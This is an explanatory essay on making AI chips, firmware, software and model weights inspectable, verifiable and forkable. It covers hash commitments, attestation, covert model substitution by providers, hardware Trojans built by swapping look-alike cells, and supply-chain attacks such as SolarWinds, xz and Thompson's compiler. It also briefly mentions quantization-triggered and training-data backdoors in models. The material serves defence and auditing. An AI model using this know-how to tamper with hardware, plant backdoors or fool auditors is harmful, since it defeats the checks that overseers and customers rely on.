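# Making AI chips, software and models inspectable and forkable

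## What it means to inspect, audit and fork an AI system

An AI system such as a chatbot depends on computer chips, the software that operates them, and a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted during training. Different companies usually make these parts, and most keep at least some of their work secret. A part is inspectable if someone other than its maker can examine it closely enough to test the maker's claims about it. It is forkable if other people can legally and practically copy it, change it and run the result without the maker's consent. The word "fork" comes from open-source software, where programmers who dislike a project's direction can copy its code and develop it separately.

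### The layers of the stack

The bottom layer is the chip design. Engineers describe the chip's logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which resembles a computer program. Design tools turn that code into a layout, the geometric drawing sent to the factory. The manufactured chip is a separate layer because a factory can depart from the layout, by accident or on purpose, and few people have the equipment to detect it.

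The layer above the chip is firmware, the low-level software that runs inside a device and starts before the operating system. A server contains many pieces of firmware, in the main processor, the network card and the AI chip. The next layers are the drivers, which the operating system uses to send work to the AI chip, and the training software, which developers use to build models.

Training data is the text, images and other material that shapes the model. The training software repeatedly feeds this material through the model, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to bring the next output closer. The final numbers are called the weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a 140-gigabyte file, and nobody can tell just by reading that file what the model will do in a given situation.

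The top layer is the service that answers users. It takes in a question, often adds instructions the user never sees, runs the weights and sends back the answer. Two services with identical weights can therefore behave differently. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists several places where an operator can steer answers without changing the weights: the model's internal activity as it runs, the probabilities of its candidate next words, the rule that picks among them, and the filters on the finished text.

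### Hashes and signatures

Every layer except the manufactured chip can be stored as files, which are easy to compare. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash; the best general method needs about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Two people can therefore check that they hold the same 140-gigabyte file by comparing their 64-character hashes over the telephone.

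A company can also publish the hash of a file that it keeps secret. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for auditing language-model services, the provider first publishes a hash of its model, which ties the provider to that model without revealing it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes it as *com* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the model and *ρ* is a fresh random number. The scheme must be hiding, meaning that *com* leaks nothing about *m*, and binding, meaning that the company cannot later pass off a different model *m′* as the one behind *com*. The random number stops an outsider from finding a guessable secret by hashing each guess and looking for a match.

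A digital signature links a file's fingerprint, or hash, to the signer. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on the hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Many devices carry their maker's public key and run only firmware that has a valid signature. The signature shows who released the firmware but not whether it is any good, and anyone who steals the private key can sign any file.

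A hash can identify only exact copies of a model's weights. Operators often quantize weights, storing them at lower precision to save memory, which changes most of the numbers slightly and the hash completely. A hash mismatch may therefore result from tampering or just from quantization. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of quantized model files in public collections, cites work by Liu and Tsai on whether such files can be rebuilt bit for bit from the publishers' originals, and other work in which researchers made quantization itself trigger malicious behaviour.

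### Four properties that people confuse

People debating "open" or "transparent" AI often conflate four questions: whether the maker has published something, whether outsiders can inspect it, whether anyone has verified that it matches what is running, and whether others can fork it.

A company's published report on its own safety tests is not inspectable, because readers have no means of testing its claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

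OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that design security components for chips, are inspectable but not verified. The essay *Trust Everything* explains that anyone can read their RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic, and look for flaws, but the layout stays closed. Reading the RTL cannot show whether a particular chip contains that logic.

Users can also verify a model without being able to fork it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests on a model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The system records a hash of the weights with the test result. When the company later serves the model, the protected area hashes the weights again and stops if the hashes differ. The user receives an attestation, a report signed with the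 chip's own key, that the tested model produced the answer. The user cannot copy the model because they never receive the weights.

An AI system that can be forked cannot always be inspected or audited by the people who use it. For example, anyone can download an open-weight model, but a customer who pays a hosting company to run one cannot see which model is answering.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. It distinguishes auditing from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how the system reaches its outputs). An auditor with the necessary records and access can examine a system that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues further divide the work into verification, which confirms a specific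 claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or the organisation behind it.

### Why governments and rivals care

A government can enforce a rule only if somebody can check compliance with it. If a law forbids companies to serve a model that has failed a safety test, inspectors need to know that the company tested the model it now serves. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that without access to the model itself, an evaluation cannot give high confidence that the result came from that model or that the developer made no changes afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change models and the surrounding software so often.

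IFP compares the AI market with the market for used cars before the odometer, when buyers feared hidden wear and held back. Once sellers could prove the mileage, trade picked up. Dishonest sellers also learned to wind odometers back, a parallel the essay does not pursue. A measuring device that stays in the seller's hands therefore needs protection against tampering by the seller.

Customers also have an interest in being able to leave their supplier. A customer who has a copy of the weights and the right to run them can keep using the model if the supplier raises its prices, changes its terms or goes bankrupt. Rival suppliers compete on this. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as facing cheaper Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers can host and customise themselves. Beyond individual customers, Elizabeth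 Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in MIT Technology Review.

A recent American lawsuit shows that dependence on an AI supplier can worry even a very powerful customer. The Department of War excluded Anthropic's model Claude from its supply chain after the company refused to relax contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped tasks requested by government users, and that a dispute over an ongoing operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. According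 to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company had told the court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them, and that the Pentagon can test them before deployment.

The ruling is contested. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology industry association, stresses the dissent, which read the statute as aimed at covert subversion, and a California court's judgment that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Inspection could have settled whether Anthropic was able to access a deployed model, but not what the contract ought to permit. Establishing what Claude would refuse to do is harder, because testing covers only the situations that testers think of. For refusals, the right to fork would have helped the Department more than the right to inspect, because the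 Department could have retrained the model itself.

### Buterin's argument from common knowledge

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gave a more general reason for openness in his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. He argues that a closed product can be perfectly secure but cannot give parties who distrust each other common knowledge that it is secure. Common knowledge requires that everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

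Two rival states might want to rely on a monitoring device that one of them built. The builder may know that the device has no back door, and it can let the other state's engineers examine the design in a locked room so that both know. But any state that joins later must either carry out its own private inspection or trust someone else's inspectors. Either of the first two states may also wonder whether the other's engineers missed a flaw or kept one secret for later use. If the builder publishes the design, each state can have its own experts examine it, and each knows that the others can do the same.

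The argument is sound, but publication alone does not produce the common knowledge. Competent people must also read the published design and check that the physical device matches it. The argument also doesn't require every component to be open. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, the weights stay secret, but strangers can still check one narrow claim about them, that they match the weights in the test, because the checking software is public and anyone can rebuild it. The hardware remains closed, and Schnabl and colleagues say that all parties must trust its vendor. Buterin's point therefore applies most strongly to the hardware and software that do the checking. IFP reaches a similar view from the engineering side and wants developers of verification hardware to work in the open, so that independent experts can look for back doors.

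### The case against disclosure

Disclosure can help competitors and attackers. Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights, so a competitor who obtains them gets that investment almost free, which is one reason companies guard them as trade secrets. Source code and design files can show attackers where a system is vulnerable. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists now, but they hold that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. They propose giving auditors deep access under controlled terms and letting the public rely on the auditors' conclusions.

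The most serious objection is that people could misuse the model. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that users can often easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A company that serves a closed model can screen requests and shut accounts. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that a developer loses control once it has published the weights.

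Few participants in this dispute hold the extreme positions. Hedlin concludes that the United States should build safer open-weight models. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic has a commercial stake because it sells closed models, writes in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and opposes a ban. The drawbacks also differ greatly across the four properties. Releasing weights for anyone to fork carries the full risk of misuse, while publishing a well-made commitment to the same weights gives an attacker practically nothing.

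### A tested model and a served model

One example involves all the layers. An auditor has tested a model and found it acceptable. Months later, a data centre, perhaps owned by a different company, serves users a model under the same name. The auditor wants to know whether it is identical to the one tested.

A provider can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that bills every request at the advertised model's rate but answers each one, with probability *ρ*, from a substitute such as an older release or a smaller model from the same family. A small *ρ* is hard to catch. If the provider swaps the model on 5% of requests, an auditor who sends 20 questions has a (1 − 0.05)<sup>20</sup> chance, about 36%, of never reaching the substitute, in which case even a perfect detector would find nothing. A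 careless test can also wrongly flag an honest provider that runs the right model in an unfamiliar configuration. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably exposes substitution by a determined provider, and called for open serving software and a way to check model hashes.

So the auditor needs evidence from inside the data centre. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes a signed statement that links a time *t* to hashes of the weights, H(*θ*), the steering policies, H(*I*), the sampling settings, H(*S*), and the serving code, H(*C*). The statement is only as trustworthy as the equipment that produces it. The table lists what the auditor would have to accept without checking.

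| Layer | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Chip design | The design contains no hidden function that could leak the chip's signing key or falsify a report |
| Manufactured chip | The factory built that design, and nobody altered or replaced the chip on its way to the data centre |
| Firmware | The device runs the version its maker signed, and that version correctly records which software starts next |
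| Drivers and training software | The drivers run the computation the service requests; the training software planted nothing in the model |
| Training data | The developer described the data truthfully, and nobody slipped in examples that teach a behaviour the tests would miss |
| Weights | The file in use has the same hash as the file the auditor tested, or is an honest conversion of it |
| Service | Every request reaches this model, with the same added instructions, filters and sampling settings as in the test |

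Corrupted training data or training software can make an audit less reliable than it seems, even if the data centre serves exactly the model that the auditor tested. The other layers directly affect whether the served model is the tested one, and each depends on the layers below it. Corrupted firmware, for example, can return the expected hash whatever file the machine has loaded, so an auditor who receives a matching hash must still check which program computed it and on what chip.

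## Open chip designs and checking what was manufactured

A signed report from a chip is of little use to an auditor who does not know which circuits the chip contains. Outsiders can help review the design if its owner publishes it. Checking the finished chip requires a microscope and gets harder as circuits shrink.

### From RTL to a packaged chip

Engineers start by writing RTL, though they usually license some blocks, such as a memory controller, from other firms. A synthesis program then translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small ready-drawn circuits that the factory usually supplies. Examples include an AND gate and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another program places the cells and draws the wires between them to produce the layout.

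Up to this point, the designers, the firms that sold them blocks, and whoever controls the design software could plant a hardware Trojan (a hidden malicious change to the circuits). A contractor could too, if the design's owner uses one. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how the owner can send the RTL or the netlist to an outside design house, which draws the layout and passes it to the foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies.

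Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a longtime open-hardware engineer, thinks that most customers control very little of this process. In a 2019 talk prepared with Sean Cross and Tom Marble, *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, he said that the typical customer supplies RTL and perhaps a rough floor plan, and leaves the rest to a service company. Makers of flagship processors do draw their own layouts, at a cost of several million dollars. But even they leave gaps where the foundry inserts its own memory blocks just before production, because its way of packing memory densely is a trade secret. Analogue circuits, the fuses that store secret keys and the ring of connection pads also arrive as closed blocks, which are prime targets for an attacker who wants to steal keys.

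The foundry next makes masks, the patterned plates through which it projects each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. The masks never look exactly like the layout, because modern foundries split one layer across several masks, distort the shapes to compensate for the optics, and repair flaws by adding metal or removing glass. Someone with access to the repair equipment could use it to change a circuit. Huang also mentions tampering with the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. This can change what a circuit does without changing its shape.

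After production, workers cut the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies, and an assembly company seals them in packages. Many packages already hold more than one die (a microSD card has at least two), so adding another takes no unusual skill. Huang found a used machine for attaching the wires, priced at $7,000. He also sketched an attack in which a very thin implant sits between the chip and the circuit board and passes signals through vertical connections in its own silicon. He estimated that this would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and be nearly undetectable. Couriers, customs officers and distributors all handle the goods on the way to the buyer. A customer can also buy a device, tamper with it and return it for resale.

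*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Maryland, scores some of these people on their power to insert Trojans. A designer, integrator and manufacturer working together score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. A designer knows which combinations of inputs almost never occur and can use one as the trigger, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, where inspectors have a better chance of finding it. The scores only rank the threats, and they are based on judgement rather than measurement. The designer and manufacturer can also be the same company. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* gives the example of Intel, which does both jobs for the chips behind its trusted execution environments.

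Huang's implants show that a buyer has to worry about tampering even after a chip is packaged. Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a Trojan at that stage, but this is right only for changes within a die.

### What open designs publish

Comparing a chip with its layout won't reveal a Trojan added by a dishonest designer, because the Trojan is in the layout too. Publishing the RTL helps because outsiders can search it.

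Chip projects that call themselves "open" publish different things. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a public list of the commands a processor can carry out. Anyone may design a RISC-V processor and keep the design secret. XiangShan, a high-performance RISC-V processor from China, publishes its design and its team's development tools. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for processor researchers, few other open designs or tools have had comparable success. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish RTL (code that describes a circuit's logic) for security components. Chip makers build Caliptra into larger processors, so an AI accelerator could include an open Caliptra block even if the rest of its design is closed.

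The Baochip-1x, a security chip that Huang helped design, is more open than most. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes it in a 22 nm process (the number is now mainly a label, with smaller numbers meaning denser circuits). According to *Baochip-1x*, a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, anyone can read and simulate every part of the chip that computes on data. The internal bus, USB circuitry, clock generator, voltage regulators and pads remain closed. Huang compares these parts to wires because whatever goes in should come out unchanged, which testers can check from outside. He concedes that such tests cannot rule out a back door.

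Because the RTL was public, a reader of the post was able to examine the encryption block. The reader objected that it seemed to use an old method of disguising its power consumption, which researchers had shown in 2005 to be leaky, and recommended the approach in OpenTitan instead. Huang replied that he had not reviewed that block, which came from his partner company Crossbar, and that the reader could well be right. Crossbar later published an explanation of its design choices.

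Security certification discourages this kind of openness. As Huang understands the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security products, evaluators treat a flaw as more serious if public source code makes it easier to find. An open chip can therefore score worse than a closed chip with the same flaw, which matters because banks and governments buy certified chips.

To draw a chip's layout, a designer needs the foundry's process design kit (PDK), which contains the rules for that process, models of its transistors and often the standard cells. Foundries usually provide the PDK only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The finished layout contains the foundry's cell drawings, so even a designer who wants to publish it cannot do so without the foundry's consent. Without a published layout, outsiders have no exact reference to compare the chip with, even if they have a good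 microscope.

### What it takes to fork an AI accelerator

Huang's chip does show the value of the right to fork. He wanted a small processor with a memory management unit, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. By his account, the British firm ARM leaves this unit out of its cheaper designs to protect sales of its expensive ones. Huang used an open RISC-V core, the VexRiscv, which he was free to build with the unit. He also raised no venture capital. Crossbar was already producing a chip with unused space, and his processors fitted into it, so one set of masks produced two products.

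An AI accelerator is a much bigger undertaking. Nvidia, AMD and Google do not publish the RTL of their data-centre accelerators. A newcomer could start from a smaller open design, such as Gemmini from the University of California, Berkeley, or NVDLA, which Nvidia released in 2017. The newcomer would still have to license or design the circuits that connect the chip to fast memory and other chips, and those circuits have to suit a specific factory process. It would also need commercial design software, a PDK, a place in the foundry's schedule, stacked memory and a company to package the chip and memory. CST, the council that advises the British government on science and technology, treats even a chip design industry without factories as a national project, with recommendations on training, finance and infrastructure.

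Patents can also hinder open chip designs. Huang wrote his own version of an input/output block from the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and published the code. He warns users that at least one patent seems to cover the block.

A few manufacturers have opened their design kits, but only for old processes. The American foundry SkyWater and the German research institute IHP both offer open kits at 130 nm, a generation that was new around 2001. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2002, a 130 nm chip, had 55 million transistors on about 146 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100 accelerator of 2022 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, about 260 times the density. At the Pentium's density, the H100's transistors would fill three 300 mm wafers. Huang thinks it could take more than a decade before a fully open silicon industry can sell competitive chips for small devices, and his estimate doesn't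 cover AI accelerators.

### Why a published design is not enough

Huang strongly supports open hardware, which makes his argument that it cannot settle questions of trust more credible. Users of open-source software can hash the program they are about to run and compare the result with the published hash, so they check the same copy that they use. Nobody can hash a chip, so someone has to examine the physical object, usually in a laboratory, and other people then handle it before it is used. Huang adapts a term from software security to describe this gap between where a chip is checked and where it is used.

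X-rays can image a chip without damaging it, but solder and copper block the view, and silicon hardly shows. Seen from above, two stacked dies can look like one die with slightly longer wires. Researchers have used the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator, to image a modern Intel processor down to its gates without destroying it. Huang objects that this microscope is the size of a building, so a buyer would have to send the chip there and trust the courier on the way back.

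He concludes that hardware should be simple enough to check and that users should be able to check it themselves. His Precursor, a handheld device for storing secrets, follows this advice. It runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of general-purpose circuits that the owner configures after buying it. A factory that does not know where on the chip the owner's processor will sit has trouble targeting it with a Trojan. These chips are expensive. bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* explains that a dedicated security chip would cost much less, but that vendors give users no way to inspect one.

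### Looking through silicon with infrared light

Huang (2023) therefore proposed a cheap inspection method, Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS). Silicon lets infrared light through, so when a lamp shines light at about 1,050 nm onto the back of the chip, the lowest layers of metal reflect it and a slightly modified digital camera records the pattern. The back of the silicon has to be accessible, as it is in a type of package common in phones. The method works on a chip in a finished product, so buyers can check the chip they will use (bunniestudios, *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*).

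The infrared images resolve details of about a micron, or 1,000 nm, which is far too coarse to show a transistor. Huang combines them with self-tests, in which a chip exercises its own logic and reports the results. A Trojan could intercept those tests and supply the right answers, but it would need a fair amount of extra circuitry, enough that the images can show whether it is there.

In May 2026 Huang applied the method to hidden memory. A secure device can overwrite or hash all the memory it knows about when it starts, so that malicious code has nowhere to remain. An attacker can defeat this with an extra memory block that stays off until a program sends a secret sequence of words. Huang writes in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) that a few extra kilobytes would not enlarge a chip like the Baochip-1x, and that their power use would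 be indistinguishable from normal variation between chips.

An extra memory block is easy to find in an infrared image. Even the smallest block is far larger than the finest details the camera can resolve, and it needs its own amplifiers and address circuits. A user can count the blocks and compare the total with the source code. Widening an existing block would also be noticeable, because each added column of memory cells needs a visible driver circuit.

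Extra rows are harder to rule out because the camera cannot resolve individual rows. In a block that holds 1,024 words of 32 bits, the smallest addition is a row of four words, or 16 bytes. An attacker who could use only the foundry's standard memory designs would have to add another level of address circuitry, which Huang expects to be noticeable. Someone inside the foundry who could redraw the block might succeed. Huang first calls detection in that case a coin toss, but then says it is certain in older processes and probable at 22 nm. Overall, he puts the limit on hidden memory at a few dozen bytes with inspection and several kilobytes without it. Sixteen bytes can hold a copy of an encryption key, but the attacker would also have to hide the logic that uses it.

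The method would reveal much less about an AI accelerator. The back of the chip is normally covered by a metal lid or a cooler, and without published RTL, an inspector who counted the memory blocks would not know how many there should be.

### Comparing electron-microscope images with the layout

A scanning electron microscope can show individual cells, but preparing the sample destroys the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the group also had their layouts.

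The group could not alter finished chips, so it altered the design files. For each chip, a "red team" made ten changes to the layout, so that the untampered chip differed from the altered layout as a tampered chip would differ from the original. Four changes made it look as if someone had replaced filler with a working cell, and the other six made it look as if someone had swapped one working cell for another. The "blue team" did not know where the changes were. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the bottom layer, where the cells are, and used software to compare every cell with the layout.

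The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It caught all 16 added cells and every replaced cell on the three older chips, but only three of the six replacements at 28 nm. It also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them at 28 nm. Dust was one cause, since a single speck can cover a whole row of cells at this scale, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A few hundred false alarms is tolerable because a person can look at each one.

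Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip, for only one or two square millimetres. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.96 square millimetres. At that rate, the same microscope would need about three and a half years to image a die the size of an H100. Faster microscopes exist, but the H100 also has much smaller features. The test covered only the cell layer, so it would not have revealed a change to the wiring above. It also assumed an honest layout, which an outside inspector may be unable to get even where the law allows reverse engineering.

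### Cells that look the same

Puschner's group hoped that better images would expose the replacements they had missed. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, indicates that images alone will not be enough. It uses the published images to examine which cells an attacker could swap unnoticed. The 2023 red team had chosen its replacements at random, but a competent attacker would choose cells that look alike.

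The 2026 paper compares cells by their vias, small metal plugs that appear as bright dots in the images. For each cell type, the software aligned 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. It then scored pairs of equally wide cells that perform different functions. The score is the share of vias that match when one pattern is laid over the other. If 12 of 16 vias match, the pair scores 0.75, and a score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

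Most pairs were easy to tell apart, with average scores between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 at 28 nm. But five pairs at 28 nm, one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm scored 1, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Nearly all the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

| Process | Replaced cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Replaced cells found with the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method | Different cells with identical via patterns |
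|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 pair |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | over 5,000 | none |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 pair |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 pairs |

The new method found all the randomly chosen replacements, including the three that the earlier software missed. However, bright blemishes in the 65 nm images produced thousands of false alarms. The method cannot detect a swap between cells with identical vias, no matter how sharp the images are.

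The researchers used such swaps to alter the layout of Ibex, an open RISC-V core that OpenTitan also uses. Three swaps at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, were enough to make the circuit that checks a program's privileges always grant access, with no change to the wiring. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks on firmware. The researchers simulated these chips but did not manufacture them. The Trojan is crude because it is always active, and a test that tries a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps.

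The researchers remedied this by telling the design software to avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs at 28 nm. This increased the chip's area by 0.013% and worsened its speed and power use by less than 0.05%. An attacker at the foundry can still use the excluded cells, but they no longer resemble anything in the design.

The remedy covers a limited class of attacks. Dorschel and colleagues assume an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another, perhaps a lone employee with access to the files. They say no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to cheat. Microscope techniques that reveal dopants could expose some otherwise invisible changes, but using them on a whole die is slow and expensive. They also predict that look-alike cells will become more common in newer processes. This is plausible because dense layouts have to be more regular.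 However, the prediction is based on one 28 nm library, and they tested nothing close to the processes used for leading AI chips.

### How many chips to destroy

An inspector who has to destroy every chip she examines can check only a sample. If she picks *n* chips at random from a large delivery in which a share *p* has been altered, the chance that she misses every altered chip is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. To keep the risk at 5%, she needs roughly 3/*p* chips, or about 3,000 if one chip in a thousand is altered. At $30,000 per accelerator, destroying 300 chips costs $9 million and destroying 3,000 costs $90 million.

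Sampling works best against an attack on the design or the masks, because every chip made from an altered mask set contains the Trojan. The share of bad chips, *p*, is then 100%, so one good examination is enough. Sampling is least effective when someone swaps a few chips later. An inspector who destroys 300 chips from a batch of 1,000 has a 70% chance of missing a single bad one.

Huang rejects checking only a sample of chips, because a single compromised server can be enough to break into a data centre. He notes that nobody would accept software updates if their computer checked only a random selection of signatures. Sampling can catch more widespread fraud. When Huang once had 1,000 robot controller boards made, about 3% failed their tests because somebody had erased the marking "engineering sample" from unqualified chips and mixed them in with the good ones. Taking apart 100 of the boards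 would have given a 95% chance of catching this.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises an altered chip when she examines one. Let *q* be the chance that her method can detect the particular Trojan. The chance of missing it is (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In 2023, the detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nm was one half. With that value for *q*, and *p* and *n* as before, she misses the Trojan 52% of the time. Destroying more chips cannot bring this below 50%, because a swap that her method can't detect in one chip will also go undetected in the others. She would do better to spend the money on a design without look-alike cells.

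The buyer also has to choose which chips to examine after the manufacturer has handed over the whole batch. Otherwise, the manufacturer could set good chips aside for her. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop of cryptographers, explores how a shared procedure could let many buyers rely on such examinations without trusting the manufacturer.

The chips that survive then need protection until they are in use. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) discusses physical unclonable functions, circuits that turn tiny random differences between chips into a fingerprint. An inspector could record each chip's fingerprint at the factory, and the buyer could check the chip against that record on arrival. A match would show that nobody had swapped the chip, but not that it was free of Trojans when it left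 the factory.

### Stacked memory and packages with many dies

The chips in these experiments were single pieces of silicon, or dies, but a modern AI accelerator is a package of many. Its memory is made of thin dies stacked and connected vertically through the silicon, and the stacks sit beside the processor dies on a shared base. Eight stacks of twelve contain 96 memory dies, not counting the processors or the control die under each stack. If one die in a thousand is bad, a package of 100 dies has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one bad die.

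Inspecting such a package means taking it apart and imaging each die against its own layout, and the layouts may belong to several companies. Huang's proposed thin implant would also use vertical connections, so finding them does not show whether a package contains an implant. Using separate dies does let the maker test each one before assembly. TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* concludes that checking where a package came from is no longer enough, and that each die needs its own cryptographic identity. TechWorks acknowledges that this works only if the foundry, the assembly company and the firm that combines the parts all apply the scheme consistently. An identity also shows only who made a die, so it does little to reassure a buyer who distrusts the maker.

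### Tiers of assurance

Examining every chip as thoroughly as possible would be too expensive, so several researchers propose doing so for only some chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which covers small controllers like those in drones, recommends measuring the power consumption of every device, a check most would pass quickly. Engineers would test the suspicious ones further and send only a few of those for X-rays or destructive examination.

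This would catch many crude substitutions. It is less effective against a careful attacker, because a dormant Trojan uses very little power, and Huang's few kilobytes of hidden memory would fall within normal variation. Dorschel and colleagues likewise recommend electrical tests as a routine supplement to the microscope, not a replacement. A screening programme should therefore also use the microscope on a random sample of chips that pass the power test. Otherwise, chips with Trojans that the power test cannot detect would never be examined.

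In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose setting the tiers by how much damage a compromised chip could do. They reviewed known attacks and countermeasures from design through manufacturing, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They want several layers of defence, with the most effort spent on the most critical chips. Neutral verification bodies would do the checking, and foundries would share production data in ways that protect their secrets. These bodies might be able to see layouts that foundries will not publish. Outsiders would then have to trust the verifiers, although several bodies answering to rival governments would be harder to corrupt than one.

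The most critical chip for AI may be quite small. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a separate guarantee processor to AI chips, which would make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done. This processor would not need the newest manufacturing process. Its makers could publish the RTL, leave out look-alike cells and choose a process old enough for microscopes to inspect the result, none of which is realistic for the accelerator beside it. Both the design and the silicon would still need review. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) stresses that where the designer is not trusted, inspectors must show both that the chip matches its design and that the design has no back door. To check the chip, it suggests either a rough comparison with devices already known to be good or a precise layer-by-layer scan.

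*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a monitoring system for existing AI hardware that needs no deep inspection of silicon and no chip that both sides trust. Instead, it relies largely on guards, access controls and checks of the wiring. Monitoring could therefore start with equipment already on the market, but someone would have to guard the building for as long as the arrangement lasts.

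## Source code, firmware and reproducible builds

Software is easier to check than silicon because anyone can hash a file. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. Binaries are very hard to read, so a company that wants to reassure inspectors usually shows them the source code. But the inspectors then need reason to believe that the binary in the data centre was compiled from that code.

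### Why clean source code proves little

A binary may come from different source code than the code people inspect. In 2020, intruders at SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, planted a program on the computer that compiled the company's product. The program swapped in an altered source file during the build and restored the original afterwards, so the developers could have reread their source code without finding anything wrong. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers.

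In 2024, engineers discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux. The attacker, who had become one of the tool's maintainers, put a crucial script in the archives from which Linux distributors built the tool, but not in the public repository, where people read the code.

The compiler may also be corrupt. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described an attack that leaves no trace in any source code. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password as a back door. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and removed the changes from the source. From then on, the corrupted binary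 produced another corrupted compiler, which added the back door to the login program, even though the source of both was clean.

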